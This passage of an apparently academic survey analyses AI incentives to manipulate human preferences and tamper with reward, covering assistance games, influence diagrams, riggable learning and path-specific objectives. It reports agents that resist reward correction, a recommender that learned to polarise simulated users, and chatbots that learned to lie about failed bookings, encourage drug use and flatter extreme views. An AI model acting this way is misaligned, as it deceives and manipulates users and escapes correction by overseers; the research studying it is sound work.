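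That reply fails if the preference also drifts. Suppose the preference has a 5% chance of switching between steps but stays fixed once the assistant has steered it, and that the assistant learns only by asking. Each answer then becomes less reliable with every step, so the assistant has to ask again. Over ten steps, its best plan without steering is to ask three times, which is worth about 8.8 on average. Steering is still worth 9.9, or 8.9 with the extra penalty, so an assistant with this objective benefits from making people more predictable. In longer runs, steering's lead grows by about 0.1 per step, while the person's objection to being steered counts only once.

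Using the initial reward avoids this, but the assistant then asks once what the person wants and provides that for the rest of the run. By the tenth step, there is a 31% chance that the person no longer wants what they are getting.

This limits Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. They argue that the assistant's success in these games depends on the true θ, whereas in RLHF it depends on human ratings, which a deceptive assistant can raise. This is right if θ is fixed, because an assistant gains nothing by tricking someone into thinking the house is finished. But the assistant may still have an incentive to change what the person truly wants, if it can.

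Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a chatbot this way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. Because the written task never changes, this amounts to initial reward. The chatbot would gain nothing by talking the simulated user into an easier task. But it would gain nothing by helping the user see that the task was a bad idea either, which a good human adviser would sometimes do.

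### Questions that create preferences

The example assumed that asking reveals a preference without changing it, but *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws on research in cognitive science to argue that people often construct their preferences during a conversation and do not simply retrieve them. Someone shopping for a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. They may never have wanted dairy and forgotten to mention it, or they may have had no view until the question came up, in which case the question influenced θ.

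The open-universe assistance game replaces the single θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. The transition function includes a probability distribution over the next set, and the reward is the number of active goals that the current state satisfies. Since goals are sentences in ordinary language, nobody can list them all in advance, and exact inference is intractable.

Ma and colleagues therefore use language models to approximate it, in a method they call GOOD. After each round of dialogue, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs, and the method uses each set's wins and losses to estimate its probability. The assistant acts on the likely sets and can ask about the others.

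In a test of 30 multiple-choice questions, these pairwise comparisons found the right answer every time it was among the candidates. Asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate, or for the probability of each, succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. So thinking of the right goal is harder than ranking the candidates.

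In grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. A language model scored the results, and its rankings of the methods generally agreed with those of human raters. However, the users were simulated from written profiles, and the scores depended on how well the result fitted the profile. The experiments show that the method can uncover preferences gradually, but not how well it copes when the preferences themselves change.

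This model also rewards the assistant for steering the shopper's preferences. If the assistant has satisfied three of a shopper's four goals and cannot satisfy the fourth, it can raise the number satisfied by persuading the shopper to want something already in the cart. In the cake example, the shopper has no initial set of goals to use as a standard instead, because the first request was too vague to settle what should go in the cart. Initial reward works best when people start with a definite preference, and Ma and colleagues argue that they often don't.

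### Guarantees for changing preferences

An assistant could also try to do without a law of drift. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game of T rounds in which the preference can be different every time and need not follow any pattern. In round t:

1. The person sees the current preference, θ⁽ᵗ⁾, and takes an action.
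2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the preference and both actions.

The person's action can be useful in itself, and it also serves as a signal. The two players have to learn what each signal should mean. The main restriction is that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. This allows for drift, since chance could decide every future change in advance, but it rules out influence.

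Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

α × (reward of the best joint policy) − (reward the players actually earned)

A joint policy consists of a rule for the person, which assigns an action to each preference, and a rule for the assistant, which assigns a response to each action. The best joint policy is the one that would have earned the most reward over the actual sequence of preferences. The players have to match a fraction α of that reward. The rules are fixed across rounds, but they respond to each round's preference, so this benchmark is demanding even when preferences change constantly.

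The paper's algorithms run in polynomial time and achieve sublinear regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The average shortfall per round, compared with 63% of the best joint policy's reward, therefore shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person tell the assistant which rule to use, regret grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate. Over 10,000 rounds, the two rates give 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

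The 63% comes from a coverage problem. Suppose the person has three possible signals, and each of the assistant's responses satisfies some preferences and not others. The assistant can link each signal to one response, so the players need three responses that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. Each further response helps less, because the others already satisfy some of the same preferences. Efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve sublinear regret against a higher fraction of the optimum unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

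To coordinate, the person works out a good joint policy from the preferences so far and follows their half of it, changing plans only rarely. The assistant learns from the rewards which response to give to each action, and adjusts quickly when the person's plan changes. This is realistic for the assistant, which needs to know only its own options, the person's actions and the rewards. But it is unrealistic to expect the person to run an optimisation algorithm on their own past preferences, and the guarantee has not been shown to hold for people who behave as they normally do.

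In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider preferences that respond to past play. They let an adversary choose each preference after seeing the history of earlier preferences and policies. They prove that for any N ≥ 3 there is a game with N preferences and N − 1 human actions in which every learning algorithm has an expected regret of at least

(N − 2)/(2N) × T

More generally, when the person has M actions, with 1 < M < N, the regret in some games is at least (M − 1)/(2M + 2) × T. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round does not approach zero in these games.

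The proof uses a game in which the person's action is only a signal, and the assistant earns 1 for naming the person's preference and 0 otherwise. With three preferences and two signals, at least one preference occurs in at most a third of the rounds. A joint policy that gives each of the other two preferences its own signal is right at least two thirds of the time.

The actual players do worse because they choose their policies independently, given the history. The assistant can link each signal to only one preference with a probability above one half. Two signals can therefore convey at most two preferences more than half the time, and the adversary picks the third. The players are then right at most half the time, so the gap is at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round, or 100 over 600 rounds.

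These bounds are relative to the full reward of the best joint policy, not 63% of it, so they do not directly contradict the earlier guarantee for the case where preferences respond to past play. With three preferences, 63% of 2/3 is 0.42, and players who are right half the time would exceed that. But once there are five preferences and four signals, 63% of 4/5 is about 0.506, just above one half, so the same argument rules out the weaker guarantee too. The gap widens as the number of preferences grows.

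An adversary is a poor model of someone influenced by their assistant, because Alice's tastes may respond to what her assistant does, but they don't change in whatever way will confuse it most. The appendix shows that no algorithm can succeed for every way preferences might depend on past play. An algorithm designed for one particular form of dependence could still do well if Alice's preferences do change that way.

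As with dynamic regret, an assistant can have low assistance regret even if it influences someone's preferences. If it steers the person in the first round so that they have the same preference in every later round, it can match the best joint policy almost exactly.

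## Influence diagrams of an agent that can change human reward

Most assistants learn what someone wants from feedback, which a training program turns into a reward model. An assistant can therefore take a shortcut to a high reward by changing the person's preferences, the feedback or the reward model. An MDP treats all three as actions that lead to high reward. A causal influence diagram distinguishes them, using a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities whose arrows show what causes what.

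### How to read the diagrams

Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a system will do if trained to maximise a given objective. Researchers have since applied them to other safety problems. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

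A diagram has three types of node. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the utilities whose sum it maximises, and circles are chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows a direct causal effect. An arrow into a square is an information link, meaning the agent observes the node the arrow comes from before it acts. The arrows never form a loop, so a preference that changes over time needs a separate node for each step.

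To see what an action could achieve, we follow the arrows forward from its square. Any route that ends at a diamond is a way the action could affect utility, and every node along it is a possible means. One node can affect another only if a route leads from the first to the second, and even then the effect may be zero, because a diagram has no numbers in it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals, which are things an agent would bring about as a means to reward.

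### The person, the feedback and the model

Suppose Alice's assistant acts twice, and Alice gives feedback in between. A program uses her feedback to update a reward model, which then scores the result.

| Node | Type | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, the assistant's first action | Decision | S₁ |
| S₂, the world after the first action | Chance | S₁, A₁ |
| θ₂, Alice's preference state after the first action | Chance | θ₁, S₁, A₁ |
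| F, Alice's feedback | Chance | θ₂, S₂, A₁ |
| M₂, the updated reward model | Chance | M₁, F, A₁ |
| A₂, the assistant's second action | Decision | S₂, M₂ |
| S₃, the world at the end | Chance | S₂, θ₂, A₂ |
| U, the model's score for the result | Utility | S₃, M₂ |

S₁, θ₁ and M₁ are chance nodes that the assistant cannot affect, because they come before its first action. The designer wants it to earn utility through A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → U, for example by buying good ingredients and then cooking them. Three other paths run through the reward model:

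- **A₁ → θ₂ → F → M₂ → U** changes the person. The assistant soothes Alice's worries about her health until she really does want burgers, and she rates them highly.
- **A₁ → F → M₂ → U** changes the feedback. Alice's standards stay the same, but the assistant asks her to rate only the dinners she enjoyed.
- **A₁ → M₂ → U** changes the model. The assistant gets into the computer that stores it and gives burgers the top score.

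The reward model could end up the same in all three cases, so no one could tell from the recorded reward which path the assistant had used. But the remedies differ. Better security could remove the arrow from A₁ to M₂, although Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. An independent survey could remove the arrow from A₁ to F. The arrow from A₁ to θ₂ remains as long as the assistant has any effect on what Alice wants.

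Everitt and colleagues call the last path reward function tampering, a term they also use for feedback tampering. They also describe input tampering, in which the agent corrupts the information that the reward function receives. For example, a car might exploit a bug in its GPS to appear to have arrived. Input tampering is harder to classify when a person does the judging. If the assistant lies to Alice about what is in a burger, it changes her beliefs, which are part of θ in a DR-MDP, but many people would say that only her feedback had changed.

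### Instrumental control incentives

A path shows that an agent could use something as a means. *Agent Incentives* defines when it has a reason to. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

E[ U with X as it would be under decision d ] ≠ E[ U ]

for some alternative decision d. Everything except X, and whatever X affects, stays as it is under the optimal policy. The inequality therefore isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

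Suppose a recommender shows someone either ordinary or polarising posts for a week. Ordinary posts leave their opinions moderate, and polarising posts make them extreme. The recommender's utility is the number of clicks per day:

| | Moderate opinions | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 4 | 2 |
| Polarising posts | 3 | 6 |

The recommender's best policy is to show polarising posts, which get 6 clicks, rather than ordinary posts, which get 4. If the user saw the polarising posts but kept the opinions that ordinary posts would have left them with, the recommender would get only 3 clicks. Because this differs from 6, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. If polarising posts got 6 clicks from moderates too, the recommender would have no such incentive, though it would still make the user's opinions extreme as a side effect.

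In a diagram with one decision, at least some choice of parameters produces an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if there is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

Under an older concept, value of control, an agent has an incentive to control any variable it would gain from setting, whether or not it can set it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note that by this standard a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it cannot cause this. The newer definition requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

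*Agent Incentives* also suggests fixing the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Only the "moderate" column then counts, so ordinary posts score higher, 4 to 3. The path through the user's new opinions no longer reaches the utility node.

### Judging by the current reward function

A more general remedy for tampering is to have the agent evaluate the future with its current reward function. In Alice's diagram, the agent would then evaluate the result with M₁ instead of M₂, and the arrow from M₂ to U would disappear.

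This still leaves a path if the agent expects M₂ to guide its later actions: A₁ → M₂ → A₂ → S₃ → U. An agent that takes this path into account is the "realistic" agent of Everitt's 2016 work on self-modification. It preserves its reward function and resists correction. If an agent ignores the change, it plans as if M₁ will guide all its later actions. This removes the information link from M₂ to A₂ in its planning, although the agent will actually act on M₂.

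Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid world. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | Possible reason to affect the reward function | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | To make reward easier to earn | Makes rocks and diamonds both count, and collects both |
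| Uses the current function and considers its later change | To preserve it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores its later change | None | Passes the user and collects diamonds |

The third agent does what the designer intended, but it has no reason to seek out the correction and passes the user only because the user is on its route.

These results assume, among other things, that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. That is plausible for a file on a computer but not for a person's preferences, because people act on them. In Alice's diagram, the path A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → U remains even if the assistant evaluates outcomes with M₁ and ignores all later changes to the model. Suppose M₁ gives one point for every dinner Alice orders through the assistant. The assistant gains nothing by altering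 M₁'s successor, but it still gains by making Alice fonder of takeaways. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) likewise argues that remedies for similar tampering problems do not work when the system tampers with its users.

Assistance games avoid tampering in another way, because the agent treats feedback only as evidence about the reward function the user intends. If the feedback cannot affect the world or the reward directly, and reveals nothing else about the world, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. That is usually good, though Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead an agent to interrogate people by force. In the diagram, no arrows lead into the intended reward function. If θ can change, replacing that node with θ₂ creates the path A₁ → θ₂ → U, which gives the agent an incentive to steer θ.

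### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers any agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The paper defines a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function after each complete history of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function the agent should expect to learn, averaged over everything that might happen.

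A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The right reward function must then depend only on facts about the environment, μ, and the history h serves only as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. The child earns 10 by following the banker's reward function, R_B, and 1 by following the doctor's, R_D.

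| What the parents would answer | Expected reward function if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with even odds of "banker" or "doctor" | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each with even odds | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

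In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get from asking the father. This action is worse for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of certain sacrifice, while any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

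A riggable process can also make an agent avoid learning. In a grid-world version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. But until it asks, it gives each career a weight of one half. It therefore goes straight for the banker's money and counts its reward as ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although it earns −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

Unriggable processes can also create bad incentives. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the reward function for a white win with the one for a black win, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Each function is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program has an incentive to make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

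Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write that reward itself. The agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope if it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. Natural shifts reward applies a similar idea to preferences.

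The drawback is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. That is a serious problem when people work out what they want as they go. If Alice changes her mind because her assistant gave her good advice, the counterfactual excludes that change just as it excludes manipulation.

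### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to remove one incentive and leave the others in place. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political opinions are an example. The method has four steps:

1. The designer divides the state into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part that the agent may use freely.
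2. The designer chooses a default action, ā, and predicts how Z would develop after it.
3. The agent scores each action a by E[U(a, Z_ā)], the expected utility if the robust part responds to a but Z develops as it would after ā.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score, observes the real state, and repeats the process.

In the recommender example, Z is the user's opinions and ordinary posts are the default. Ordinary posts then score 4 and polarising posts score 3, even though polarising posts would actually get 6.

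The default can also be a whole policy that the designer trusts. If that policy is too hard to simulate, the designer can use a rule for how Z usually changes, or freeze Z at its present value. Rewarding the recommender according to the user's original opinions freezes Z in this way. Judging by the current reward function does too, with the reward function itself as the delicate part.

A path-specific agent does not try to keep Z constant. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path, for a reward of 1, or by a short path, for a reward of 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

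### When preferences are unstable

Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if Z is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing Z are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as an assumption that someone has to check, and they have no general way to prove it.

The path-specific recommender can fail if the numbers change slightly. Suppose moderates like polarising posts slightly more than ordinary ones, so that the 3 in the table becomes a 5. The recommender now shows polarising posts because 5 is more than 4, and the user's opinions become extreme. Giving the recommender no credit for this change does not make the user any better off.

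Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, point out another difficulty: the agent may have no data on the counterfactual situation it has to predict. In their example, a game company's algorithm chooses opponents for new players to get them to buy expensive weapons. Losing to someone with a flashy mace makes a player overrate maces, but it also starts to teach them how to use one. To remove the incentive to mislead, the algorithm has to predict what a player with the new skill and the old opinion would buy, but no such player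 exists. The data fit equally well if the skill alone makes people buy maces, and an algorithm that learns this explanation will keep choosing opponents with maces.

The recommender has the same problem. Everyone who sees a week of polarising posts ends up with extreme opinions, so nobody can observe whether moderates would click 3 times or 5, and the right decision depends on that number. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the prediction model on posts offered individually. One reader replied to Armstrong and Gorman that using only one post per user would leave very little data.

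The developers of the diagrams agreed that an agent without a control incentive may still influence a variable, and added the word "instrumental" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Their objection seems right for agents that learn from ordinary data. A designer with an accurate simulator of a person could avoid the problem by setting the opinion and the skill separately, but few designers have one.

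### Strength, long horizons and several decisions

The graphical test does not measure the strength of an incentive, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. This matters in Bob's case, where the best policy under real-time reward is to leave him alone in a two-step run but to convert him in a three-step run. Both runs have a path from the first action through his preference state to a later reward, so the diagram cannot show which policy is best.

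The test also doesn't show which way an agent would influence human reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines which specific outcomes an agent intends to cause, which could distinguish a system that intends to convert Bob from one that intends to keep him as he is.

The test also covers only one decision. Modellers can apply it to longer problems by fixing a policy for later decisions, but a general theory is harder. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gave the first complete graphical test for several decisions. It identifies which variables an agent could benefit from observing, but leaves instrumental control incentives to future work. A diagram is "soluble" if, roughly, the agent still has all the relevant information from earlier decisions when it makes each new one. An assistant that forgets its past conversations with Alice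 may not meet this condition. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) took a step towards covering such cases.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. They prove that an ordinary agent can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, while the MONA agent has none beyond the current step. An assistant trained this way has no incentive to soften Alice's standards today to get better ratings next month.

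The assistant still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its present action. If Alice is the overseer, it benefits from soothing her whenever that immediately raises her approval. Her standards may then stay lower when she judges the next action, even though the assistant had no incentive to cause that later effect. Under this method, the assistant also misses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

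All these diagrams treat the person as part of the environment. In Alice's diagram, F is a chance node, so her ratings follow a fixed conditional distribution. If she chooses her ratings to train the assistant, F should be a decision node, and she needs her own utility node. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes such multi-agent diagrams and extends them to players who are unsure what causes what. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* uses Koller and Milch's definition, under which one decision strategically relies on another if changing only the policy at the second can make an optimal rule for the first no longer optimal. The assistant's second action relies on Alice's ratings in this sense, because the best response to five stars depends on how readily she gives them.

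## Defining and testing influence on a person's reward

An influence diagram can show that an assistant may have a reason to change what someone wants, but not whether it will do so. Carroll and colleagues instead define influence by comparing how the person's preference state develops when the system acts with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing.

### The definitions

The no-action policy, π_noop, does nothing at every step. The paper uses it to define three terms:

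1. The natural evolution of the preference state is the probability distribution over sequences (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) that the no-action policy produces.
2. A policy π influences the person's reward if it produces a different distribution: P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).
3. An objective U creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under U influences the person's reward.

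Suppose Alice's weekly chance of lapsing is 10% when her assistant does nothing. The assistant influences her if it raises that chance to 30% or lowers it to 2%, since the definition doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The definition also treats any change not caused by the system as natural, so lapses caused by a burger chain's advertising count as part of Alice's natural evolution.

An incentive to influence a person exists only if every optimal policy influences them, so there is no incentive if a policy that doesn't influence them is also optimal. For example, if ordinary and polarising posts got a recommender equally many clicks, it would have no incentive to polarise anyone, but training could still produce a recommender that does.

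The list of preference states also ends one step too early. In a one-step run, the list contains only θ₀, which no policy can change, even though the best policy under final reward converts Bob to conspiracy theories. Adding θ_H, the state after the last action, fixes this.

### Longer and shorter runs

Whether an objective creates an incentive for influence can depend on the length of the run. Under real-time reward, the best policy leaves Bob alone if the run has two steps but converts him if it has three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two preference states and no randomness, where a change in the person can't be reversed. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward per step after changing the person than it could without changing them, real-time reward creates an incentive for influence in any sufficiently long run.

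The gain per step can be tiny. If someone yields a reward of 5 per step as they are and 6 once they have changed, and changing them reduces total reward by 1,000, the extra reward makes up for that loss after 1,000 steps.

Shortening the planning horizon can also create incentives for influence. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more reward from people who still trust the recommender, but it leaves them disillusioned, and they then give lower rewards. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows them clickbait, while one that plans further ahead shows news until the last step, when losing their trust no longer matters. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

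### An agent that maximises randomness

The earlier graphical test checks for an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent's effect on a variable is a means to its utility. Carroll and colleagues illustrate how their own test differs with an agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. Its utility doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. But if random behaviour changes the person, every optimal policy influences them, so the objective creates an incentive for influence by the third definition.

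The random agent shows Bob conspiracy theories half the time. The chance that he stays natural through all five steps is ½⁵, or about 3%, compared with 100% if the system does nothing.

The two tests can also differ in the other direction. In a two-step run under real-time reward, the best policy does nothing and earns 20. If the agent still did nothing but Bob's preference state changed as if it had shown him the theories at the first step, the agent would earn 10 − 100 = −90. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on Bob's preferences, because it benefits from keeping them as they are. It has no incentive for influence, because they stay as they are when it does nothing.

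In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a third test. They compare the policy a system learned with the one that the same training would have produced in a world where its actions could not affect preferences. If the two policies ever choose differently, the system exploits user tampering. This test doesn't need a no-action policy, but it too gives an odd result in one of these cases:

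| Case | Incentive for influence | Instrumental control incentive | User tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that maximises randomness, with Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Real-time reward, two steps with Bob | No | Yes | No |
| Real-time reward, three steps with Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommender that withholds clickbait to keep people's trust, with news as the default | Only at the last step | Yes | Yes |

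The recommender in the last row would always show clickbait if clickbait didn't damage trust. It behaves differently because its actions can affect trust, so it meets the definition of user tampering even though it leaves people unchanged.

Someone deciding whether to release a system should use the outcome test, because side effects can harm people just as deliberate strategies can. That test requires a forecast of how preferences would change with and without the system. The graphical test requires only the causal structure and helps a designer see which incentives a different objective would remove. The user tampering test is best suited to simulations, where a researcher can switch off the effect of actions on preferences and retrain the system.

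### What counts as doing nothing

A recommender has to show something and a chatbot has to answer to be useful, so the no-action policy is hard to define in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and they advise more caution about influence where the policy is especially hard to define. In the clickbait example, the only actions are showing news and showing clickbait. They use news as the default because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

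Changing the default can reverse which recommender counts as influencing people. If the default is to show clickbait, a recommender that shows clickbait has no influence, and one that shows news influences people by preserving their trust.

A numerical example shows how much the size of the influence can vary. Suppose a recommender gives each user a 15% chance per week of developing extreme opinions, which they then keep. After ten weeks, 80% of users have extreme opinions. The other numbers, also invented, are for three possible defaults:

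| Default | Weekly chance | Extreme after ten weeks | Recommender's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | 2% | 18% | +62 points |
| Newest posts first | 10% | 65% | +15 points |
| Most popular posts first | 20% | 89% | −9 points |

A company could truthfully report that its recommender reduces extremism, and a critic could truthfully report that it increases extremism more than fourfold.

The designer's choice of default also affects cautious objectives such as ParetoUD, which compares every policy with inaction and so can preserve a bad default as well as a good one. Suppose Bob's feed shows conspiracy theories by default. Any policy that ever withholds them is worse than the default for influenced Bob, so ParetoUD accepts only the policy of showing them at every step.

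For a chatbot, the default could be silence, a refusal, last year's model or a human adviser. Silence affects someone who relies on the chatbot differently from someone who has never used it. The no-action policy does nothing from the first step, so it describes a life without the chatbot. Switching the chatbot off later is a different policy and has its own effects.

### Reference policies and influence budgets

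Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the no-action policy with a reference policy, π₀, that can differ from one setting to another. An educational chatbot, for example, could have a human tutor as its reference. They measure influence at step t as a distance between average preference states:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

The paper limits Δ(t) to δ_max at each step and limits its sum over the run to an influence budget, B. Designers can therefore permit some influence, whereas Carroll and colleagues' definition only separates policies that influence the person from those that don't.

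Suppose Alice's weekly chance of lapsing is 10% under the reference policy and 30% when her assistant soothes her worries. If wanting to eat well counts as 1 and having lapsed counts as 0, the gap between the two policies' averages is 0.2 after one week, peaks at 0.42 in week five and falls to 0.32 by week ten, because by then Alice might well have lapsed under the reference policy too. The ten gaps add up to about 3.6. Ten weeks of soothing would therefore exceed a budget of 3 for the total, and would also exceed a cap of 0.4 on the gap in any one week.

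The budget penalises lasting changes heavily. A permanent shift of 0.1 uses up a budget of 5 in fifty steps, even if the system caused it in one conversation and the person is glad of it. The cap limits the distance from the reference, however slowly the person got there, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

These limits use averages, so they can miss polarisation and rare but large changes. Suppose θ is a political position from −1 to 1, everyone would stay at 0 under the reference policy, and a recommender moves half its users to each extreme. The average is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the change because it compares whole distributions.

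Neither approach determines which baseline is right. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. Estimating what would have happened under the chosen baseline is another problem.

### A recommender that polarises simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans used simulated users to test whether a standard learning algorithm would discover how to exploit changeable people. In each run, a recommender showed one user 30 posts, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each, and received a reward of 1 for every click.

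Each user had a separate probability of clicking on posts from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on research into polarisation on social media to assume that posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely, on average, to click on posts from their own side. They capped the click probabilities at 0.75.

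They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. It could see how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked on, but not the user's preferences. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the run, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's politics.
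2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. The posts did not change centrists' preferences, and the recommender showed them what they already liked. It also used this strategy with simulated users that were not part of its training.

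The second stage follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each right-wing post raises a left-wing user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.44. Showing a right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks now and gains 0.04 on every later left-wing post, so it increases total expected clicks if at least eight left-wing posts remain.

The result is not surprising, since this form of Q-learning converges on the best policy and polarising users increased reward in the simulation. It does show that a system can learn to polarise users from clicks alone, without a model of their opinions. The extra reward was small. A simple policy that chose sources at random for the first third of the run, then stuck to the one with the most clicks per post, earned similar rewards. Even so, the recommender learned to polarise users each time it was retrained.

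### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, carried out a related experiment on language models, also with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by a language model, which gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. A training algorithm then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely. The conversations had one or two exchanges and covered four kinds of situation:

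| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Getting the user to try something harmful, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the risks |
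| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, though all these models are far weaker than those of 2026.

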